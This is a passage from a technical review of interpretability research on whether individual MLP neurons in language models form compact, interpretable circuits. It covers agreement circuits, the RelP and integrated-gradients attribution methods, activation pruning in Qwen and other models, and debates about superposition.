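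In the same paper, the researchers tested the effect of deleting the neurons most implicated in a concept. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could learn to use gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, compared with an ideal of 50%.

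| Ablated in the Pythia classifier | Correct profession | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 features | 88.5% | 54.3% |

In Gemma, ablating the 43 neurons most involved in gender increased the match with gender from 81.9% to 84.3%. Marks and colleagues conclude that these neurons also helped identify the profession.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's activations, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity, so their comparison provides little evidence about the hidden units of an MLP block. Their results still contributed to a common belief that neurons are a poor basis for circuits.

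### Measuring neurons before their outputs are summed

In 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to evaluate it. Circuits made of the MLP's hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP block's output.

The choice matters because one neuron can contribute to many output coordinates. If a neuron has the output vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), an experimenter can keep its whole contribution by keeping either one hidden unit or all four output coordinates, but each of those coordinates also contains contributions from many other neurons.

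The factor of 100 is large enough to remove most of the earlier gap. Dividing the 50,000 neurons that Marks and colleagues needed in Gemma-2-2B by 100 would give 500, the same as their number of features. This comparison is rough because their neurons also included coordinates from attention blocks and the residual stream. However, Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B and again found a factor of about 100 between hidden units and MLP outputs.

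### Integrated gradients

Both groups initially chose their circuits with integrated gradients. For one neuron and one sentence pair, the method has three steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation on the original sentence, *a*, and on the sentence with the other subject, *a′*.
2. Run the original sentence again with the activation set to evenly spaced values between *a′* and *a*. At each value, calculate the slope, meaning how fast *m* changes with the activation.
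3. Average the slopes and multiply by the difference in activation.

score = (a − a′) × average slope

With enough steps, this gives the exact effect of changing that one activation, but each step requires another gradient calculation. Arora and colleagues used ten steps. For the earlier neuron, whose effect is capped at 1, going from 0 to 2 in ten steps gives a slope of 1 at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a slope of 0 at the later values, if we count the corner at 1 as flat. The average slope is 0.4, which multiplied by the change of 2 gives a score of 0.8, although the true effect is 1.

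### RelP

*RelP* (2025) describes a method that calculates the gradient only once and tests it on agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method concurrently, applied it to individual MLP neurons in Llama:

1. Run the model normally and record all activations.
2. When calculating the gradient, treat every nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, which is the one that gives the correct result on this sentence.
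3. Wherever the model multiplies two signals together, halve the gradient.
4. Multiply the resulting slope by a − a′, or by *a* alone if there is no second sentence.

For example, Swish multiplies its input *z* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *z*. At z = 3, that number is about 0.953, so the output is 2.86. The true slope there is about 1.09, so multiplying input by slope gives 3.26 instead of 2.86. RelP uses 0.953 as the slope, which recovers the output exactly. It also holds constant the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream and the weights that set how much each attention head takes from each token.

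The halving corrects for double counting in gated neurons. If Swish gives 2.86 and the other factor is 2, the activation is 5.72. Each factor's slope is the other factor, so input times slope gives each factor a score of 5.72, for a total of 11.44. Halving both scores brings the total back to 5.72. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the scores add up correctly from layer to layer.

The scores can add up to the correct total and still be wrong for individual neurons. Because RelP fixes the attention weights, a neuron gets no credit for changing a later head's attention weights. RelP also fails on the capped neuron. At a = 2 the ReLU is off, so its fixed multiplier is 0, and the neuron scores 0 even though removing it would lower the output by 1. The evidence for RelP is therefore mainly experimental. Arora and colleagues use the modified gradient only to choose a circuit, then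 measure faithfulness and completeness by ablation in the real model, so a badly chosen circuit should do worse on both measures.

The choice of method may matter less for the highest-ranked neurons on a simple task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for grammatical agreement in Pythia-1B. The shared neurons were 79% of those that either method selected, compared with 16% in Li and Subramani's work.

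### A circuit of about 100 neurons

With RelP, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough to control agreement, and that about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP made neuron circuits about as small as circuits of SAE features. Neuron circuits also did well when the researchers chose them using only the first sentence of each pair, which matters for behaviours with no obvious matched inputs.

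This is strong evidence that few neurons carry the difference between singular and plural subjects in these sentences. But mean ablation keeps the other neurons at their average activations, and the model may still depend on those averages, so the result does not show that the other neurons can be removed.

Arora and colleagues also tried zero ablation, which removes those averages too, and hidden neurons still gave the smallest circuits. But the score compares only two verb forms. A model that could no longer write English could still score well if it preferred "have" to "has" after a plural subject. The circuit's size is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons the model needs per token on ordinary text.

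The count also treats the same neuron at two token positions as two items. For example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears three times in one circuit, at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues tried to prune the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

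### What else the selected neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-item circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, using automatically written descriptions and each neuron's top-activating examples. Several of the highest-scoring neurons were clearly linked to grammar. Neuron 12056 activates strongly negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they". It activates positively, though less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Its automatic descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and direct references to objects or concepts, but not English plurals.

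Another high-scoring neuron is positive at the end of pairs of names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Its role in agreement makes sense, because two names joined by "and" take a plural verb. But that role would not be obvious from the examples alone, and someone who saw only the positive ones might think the neuron responds to lists of scholars.

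Other descriptions look unrelated to the task, mentioning production processes in the chemical industry, the letter "G" in train station names, and names such as Lamborghini. The descriptions may be wrong, as Huang and colleagues found for many neurons in GPT-2 XL, or these neurons may have several roles. Attribution doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because it shows that a neuron pushes towards "have" or "has" in these sentences, but not what the neuron does in a text about chemistry. One could investigate this by tracing what activates the neuron in each setting, as Dreyer and colleagues did for image classifiers.

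### Eighteen neurons and one direction

Yao and colleagues looked for an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1B. They combined high-scoring neurons with a few chosen by another method, then removed three that made little difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the information to the last word before the verb, and the other eight neurons act there.

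The full model gave the correct verb a log probability 3.48 higher than the incorrect one. Mean-ablating the circuit reduced this difference by 78%, to 0.76. Switching the subject between singular and plural would move the difference from +3.48 to −3.48. Giving only the circuit the activations it has for the switched subject moved it to −2.29, 83% of the way.

The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, where the two figures were 73% and 82%. It failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". A circuit can therefore pass tests on several new kinds of sentence and still miss part of how the model handles the same grammatical rule.

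The ten neurons at the subject are the best candidates for single-feature neurons. They are highly active on plural nouns, and their activations are similar on singular nouns and on words that are not nouns. But none of them is the model's only representation of number. Yao and colleagues found a single direction in the attention head's 256-dimensional output that had about the same effect on agreement as the whole output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B. One attention head writes the subject's number as a direction in the residual stream, a few neurons in the last MLP blocks read it, and the direction is the same for English and Spanish.

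In these models, the feature "plural subject" is therefore better described as a direction that several neurons help to write or read. Finding those neurons by attribution is useful, but calling each one "the plural feature" would confuse the feature with the neurons that process it.

The neurons can also change while the behaviour stays much the same. Early in Pythia-1B's training, it took about 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures. By the end it took about 31, although accuracy on agreement had fallen slightly, from 99.0% to 94.8%. One of ten smaller models went through an abrupt disruption late in training that did not affect its agreement behaviour. Before the disruption, 12 neurons were enough to reach 50%. At the end of training it took 30, none of them among the original 12.

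### Reconstruction error and mixed neurons

The neurons' contributions add up to the MLP block's output, apart from any constant term, but an SAE only approximates the activations it describes. Marks and colleagues report that this approximation misses 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M. They add the missing part to the circuit as "error nodes", each a whole vector that nobody can interpret directly. A single error node can therefore carry far more information than a single neuron, and Marks and colleagues say the two cannot be compared fairly.

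The error nodes matter more than their size suggests. Marks and colleagues found that removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that doing the same in an agreement circuit in Gemma-2 2B destroyed performance. A small feature circuit that relies on error nodes therefore contains unexplained vectors as well as readable features.

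Neurons are exact, so they avoid this problem, but that does not make them easier to interpret. When Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable both were, SAE features scored significantly higher. The neurons in that study were again arbitrary coordinates, so the result may understate how interpretable hidden units are. Arora and colleagues point out that SAE features also have defects. Training can split one concept among several features, or leave a general feature inactive on examples where a more specific feature activates instead.

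Neurons have an advantage for finding what the model depends on, because they describe everything in the MLP block. SAE features may still be better for labelling a computation, provided the researcher reports how much of the effect passes through the error nodes.

Equal circuit sizes also do not show which basis is more compact, because the size depends on how researchers select the parts. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes training a mask to select SAE features instead of ranking them by attribution. One resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 95% with fewer than 20 features. A fair comparison would train a mask over neurons in the same way on the same task.

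### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement depends mainly on one property of the subject. Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct presumably has to infer first that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used learned features to find such a step in a different model.

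RelP selected 257 neurons for this question, after the researchers excluded 12 that were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset they studied. Those 12 scored high without being specific to any task, so a high score alone does not identify a feature of the task.

The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from the 257 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

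To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and observed the model's answer. For five of the six groups, this changed the top answer in a way that matched the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, even though its neurons had high scores and fitting descriptions. Other neurons may have compensated, or the group may do something its name does not describe.

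The most convincing result concerns a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23. In most of 50 questions about different cities, varying the neuron's strength from zero to twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's effect is therefore consistent across these questions, but as with the "John" neuron, this doesn't show whether it has the same role in other text.

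The groups give good evidence that some neurons in the circuit have readable roles, but the researchers chose those 23 neurons partly because they were readable. The other 234 make up 91% of the circuit. A useful control would be to scale groups of the same size, drawn from those 234, by the same factors and see how often the answer changes.

### An exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B

*do we need sparsity afterall*, an online post reporting roughly 20 hours of work, tried a similar task on Gemma-2-2B with a simpler attribution method. It ranked neurons by the difference in activation between a prompt about Dallas and one about San Francisco, multiplied by the gradient. Copying activations from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%.

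The post's summary attributes this to one neuron, number 270 in layer 19. The detailed account describes changes at several token positions, with that neuron responsible for about 70–80% of the predicted effect. The prediction was about 35% too high, as expected from a method that treats the model as linear even for a large change.

A commenter objected that sorting neurons by gradient would find some with large effects even if the neurons were random. The author replied that the top neurons also had sharper activation peaks, about twice as high as average relative to their usual variation. But the ranking favours neurons whose activations differ greatly between prompts, and the author found that these tend to have sharper peaks anyway. A sharp peak also doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning.

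The more informative case is neuron 3428 in layer 18, which is strongly negative on "is" when a capital or state is about to follow. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for "Austin" over "Dallas" by about 0.13 but increased its preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento", although the neuron had looked like one that promotes the answer. Whether it helps or hinders the correct answer under attribution therefore depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses for comparison.

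## Keeping only the strongest activations in large language models

The agreement circuits account for one choice between two verb forms. Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire asked how few neuron activations a model needs to predict text in general, and how well people can describe what the neurons do. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters, and published the results on November 10, 2026.

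Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, where an ordinary (dense) transformer has one MLP block. A router picks a few experts to process each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token. Only about 3 billion parameters are active on any one token, as "A3B" in the name indicates.

### Removing 92.2% of the activations

The experts that the router picks in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 3,776, or 92.2%, to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

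Deleting all the weak activations at once is a stricter test than deleting them one at a time, because it also shows the damage from losing both members of a redundant pair, like A and B under their shared cap. The result is therefore good evidence that most of the model's predictions depend mainly on a small share of these neurons.

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These percentiles compare an activation with the same neuron's other activations, whereas the pruning rule compares different neurons on the same token. Suppose one neuron's activation never exceeds 0.2 and another's is usually about 3. The pruning rule may delete the first neuron's highest activation and keep an ordinary activation of the second. The rule also does not account for the length of the output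 vector, so it can delete a neuron that adds more to the residual stream than one it keeps.

Some weak activations appear to matter for reasoning. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which implies that the basic pruning rule had damaged it. In a gated neuron, the product of two negative factors is a positive activation, but usually a weak one, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. If g · x is −1.28 and u · x is −2, the activation is 0.56. If they are 1.28 and 2, it is 2.0.

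A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors, each of which can be positive or negative, so there are four possible combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for examining these neurons, reports that the combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A neuron's strongest positive activations mostly occur when both factors are positive, so a description based on them could miss what the neuron does when both are negative.

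### Subcircuits and modes

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and how later neurons use its output. They call the result a subcircuit. They then grouped each neuron's subcircuits into modes, which are sets of activations with the same computational function.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. When a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough to describe. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

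Dreyer and colleagues' virtual neurons also separated a neuron's roles, but used only its inputs from the layer below. A method that also includes later neurons can recognise when different inputs have the same effect. The "John" neuron, for example, has different causes in its two contexts but promotes the same word in both. A method might count two modes here if it gave more weight to the causes, or one if it gave more weight to the effects, so the number of modes depends partly on how the method groups subcircuits.

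Counting a neuron as having mostly one mode can also hide a rare function. The paper's appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Suppose a second mode accounts for 1% of a neuron's total effect and no other neuron performs that function. A description of the neuron's main mode would be almost complete, but deleting the neuron would remove the rare function entirely.

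Researchers who work with neurons can trace circuits in the original network, without training transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLP blocks using learned features. J Bostock noted this practical advantage in a reply to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues tested their AI agents' descriptions of neurons in several ways. In the detection test, the judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire.

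The comparison was easy because the alternatives were random text. A judge that knew only that a neuron responds to American states could distinguish passages about Colorado from most random passages, but would fail if the alternatives were about Utah. An accurate judge can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so the neuron would fire in only 16% of the flagged passages.

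In another test, simulation, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron, inserted the simulated activations, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the high-activation range, simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is stronger evidence than detection because it tests predictions of how strongly the neuron fires, not just whether it fires, and weights errors by their effect on the model.

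The 73% is a share of the recovery ceiling, not of all the damage. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the recovery ceiling is 0.008, a simulation that reaches 73% of the ceiling recovers 0.0058, or 58% of the total.

In a test called input synthesis, the agents used the descriptions to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised accidental similarities among existing examples would be unlikely to lead to such passages. But the test favours descriptions of what activates a neuron most, so a description could pass and still omit the neuron's weaker responses.

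### Cammarata's 90%

Cammarata's estimate is for poles rather than neurons, in a different model, the dense Qwen3-32B. A neuron's positive activations form one pole and its negative activations form the other. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main role, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related roles. Another 2–4% remained unexplained.

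The share of whole neurons with a single main job at each pole could be lower than the share of poles with a single main job. If 10% of poles lack one, the share of neurons is 90% if those poles always occur in pairs within a neuron, and 80% if no neuron has two of them. Even a neuron with a single main job at each pole can have different jobs at the two poles.

The estimate depends heavily on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores activations. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on technologies of the period, such as steam engines. If its strongest activation were 10, a researcher who counted only activations above 5 might conclude that the neuron represents one ship, but with a cutoff of 1 might conclude that it represents sea travel and steam power. Cammarata says that weak activations usually add related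 things rather than making the neuron incoherent.

A threshold can also be set by percentile, but Cammarata is wary of using the same percentile for every neuron. If a neuron fires clearly on only 0.1% of tokens and is close to zero on the rest, its top 3% of activations would contain 29 values close to zero for every clear firing. For a neuron that fires clearly on 20% of tokens, the top 3% would all be clear firings.

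One of Cammarata's tools also made the *Titanic* neuron seem to have unrelated functions, because it used only the text before each activation. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

Cammarata calls the 90% figure a rough pointer and doubts that a single score matters. In smaller sets examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when considering only strong activations. That is a weaker standard than having one main job, since a neuron with two related jobs meets it. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

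### The same test on 23 models

On November 28, 2026, inneratom-ai published a replication of the pruning test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

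| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Dividing the number of neurons kept by these shares gives a total of about 37,000 neurons in the smallest model and 1.33 million in the largest, a 36-fold increase. The share in the largest model is 0.57 times the share in the smallest, so the number of neurons kept grew about 20.5-fold (36 × 0.57).

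The shares are also well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's headline result, so that figure does not describe language models in general. The neurons have not necessarily become less clear as their numbers grow, since a larger model may represent more properties of each token, with a separate neuron for each. The result matters more for how much work it takes to understand a prediction, because a researcher studying the largest Gemma 3 would start with 286,000 neurons on a single token.

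Part of the increase could come from the study measuring damage as a percentage rise in loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute rise. For example, a 2.9% limit allows a rise of 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2. Staying within the smaller rise may require more neurons.

The neurons a model needs also change from token to token. Dhar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *NeuroPrefetcher* that about 82–85% of active MLP neurons remain active on the next token. At that rate, between 43,000 and 51,000 of the 286,000 neurons would be new on each token. They use this overlap to run models too large for a device's memory. Their system keeps all the weights in storage and loads those of newly active neurons as needed. It does not delete inactive neurons, because they may be needed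 a few tokens later.

### The shared expert and the router

Goodfire's count left out the shared expert. Tigges and colleagues pruned only the experts that the router had picked and left all the shared expert's neurons running. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule, not 7.8%. That is what one would expect if the shared expert has about 512 neurons in each layer:

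(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 832 / 4,608 ≈ 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them, about 553 per layer, to stay within the 2.9% limit. That is 1.7 times the original 320, but fewer than 832 because a joint ranking can also delete weak activations in the shared expert. The model still uses its neurons sparsely, but less so than the original figure suggests.

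The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent to that expert. If an expert receives only the words "the", "a", "this", "that" and "these", even a neuron with random weights can have its strongest activations on at most five different words.

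inneratom-ai checked this explanation in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with k-means instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Goodfire tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the same explanation may not apply.

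The routing problem concerns selectivity, so it does not undermine the pruning result. It also cannot explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

### What a small rise in average loss can hide

If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. That average could come from a rise of 0.058 on every token, which would hardly matter. It could also come from no change on 99% of tokens and a rise of 5.8 on the other 1%, where the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330.

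Removing a rare feature barely raises the average loss. If removing each of 116 features raised the loss by 5 on a different 0.01% of tokens, the average would rise by only 0.058.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a similar argument about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE that captured only 10% of a model's features might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq therefore suggested asking how much less training compute would produce an equally poor model. For example, if ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 2.9% rise corresponds to roughly halving the training compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is hard to find the right curve for this conversion.

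Weak activations could carry important information. In 2022, Anthropic tested SoLU, an activation function intended to make neurons easier to interpret. It raised the share of neurons for which people quickly found a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, while the model performed about as well. But the researchers also found evidence that SoLU can hide features that do not align with neurons, by making their activations small. A later normalisation step restores their size. For example, normalising the activations (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to have a standard deviation of 1 gives (1, −1, 1, −1).

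Qwen's neurons use a different activation function, so the SoLU experiment shows only that a network can carry features in this way. A feature spread over 1,000 weakly active neurons would lose most of its signal if an experimenter kept only 320 activations. It is unclear whether Qwen has important features of this kind. To find out, researchers could report the rise in loss token by token and examine the worst-affected tokens, or measure the loss separately on text that contains rare features.

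The answer also depends on the text used for the test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked which prompts and documents it was based on. testingthewaters argues that interpretability should help people anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For that purpose, an explanation of a neuron is useful only if a researcher learns more from it than from reading the prompt.

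testingthewaters proposes several harder kinds of text. One is a sequence from an artificial environment with randomly chosen rules, which the model would have to learn from the prompt. Others are gibberish, strange tokens that make models behave erratically, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The post also suggests system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training. A model might need many more neurons on such text, or use neurons in ways that their descriptions do not cover. Input synthesis does test descriptions beyond existing text, but it searches for text that fits a description, whereas these tests would look for cases where the description fails.

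### Disagreement about superposition

Researchers also disagree about what the Goodfire results imply for superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August, start from the view that models use superposition and that each neuron's activation contributes to several features. They also point out that, even if researchers find the right features, large weights can connect two features that are never active together, which suggests an interaction that does not occur in practice. Tracing subcircuits from activations on actual text avoids some of these false connections, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing. A list of a neuron's largest weights can still include them.

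By contrast, in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons. If these are the right components, the MLP block would not need to fit several into each neuron. Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with capacity to spare does not need superposition anywhere.

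This position is compatible with the circuits for grammatical number. In those circuits, a feature was a direction in the residual stream that several neurons read or wrote. If Linsefors is right, selected neurons could have clear roles even though the features they read overlap.

Nanda found Cammarata's essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It now tries to solve particular problems in AI safety and measure its progress on them. From that point of view, clearer neurons would matter most if they helped with such a problem.

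In the same news report, Cammarata said that some people had taken the claims too far, that the essay did not offer a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was an open question.

### Few active neurons can have many meanings

The pruning result measures how many neurons a model needs on a token, not how many meanings each neuron has. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and represents 1,000 unrelated features, ten of which activate each neuron. If each feature is present on 0.5% of tokens, independently of the others, each neuron is active on about 5% of tokens. An experimenter could therefore remove about 95% of the activations on an average token without loss, even though every neuron has ten unrelated meanings.

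Rare features also allowed superposition to develop in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Sparse activity is therefore expected whether each neuron has one meaning or many, so the 92.2% figure alone cannot show which is the case.

Neurons can also each have one meaning even when all of them are active at once. Suppose each of 100 neurons measures a different property that every token has, such as its position in the text or the length of the current sentence. All 100 would be active on every token, and removing any of them would lose information.

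Goodfire's evidence that neurons have few meanings therefore comes from the modes and the tests of descriptions. Shone and Dunlap provide some support from a different model, where they found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron in the imaginary layer would also usually contribute only one of its ten meanings at a time, so it could produce the same result.

Training a model to use few neurons at a time may make its neurons easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a model that keeps only its strongest activations during both training and use. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons, then used them to judge whether each neuron was active or silent in 20 new examples. Its judgments were right 86.6% of the time, a 43% relative improvement over a dense model with the same loss. The dense model's accuracy was therefore about 61%,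 not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the sparse model was trained under this restriction, so the result does not show that the neurons left after pruning an ordinary model are equally easy to describe.

Even neurons with clear individual roles may make sense only as a group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. The model uses them for ordinary numbers and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Different groups of these neurons track patterns that repeat at different intervals.

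In a simplified example, a neuron with a repeat interval of 2 can distinguish odd numbers from even ones, and a group of neurons with an interval of 5 can identify the remainder after division by 5. If a number is odd and its remainder is 2, its last digit must be 7. A researcher could describe every neuron correctly and still miss the feature "ends in 7", because only the combination of the two signals represents it.
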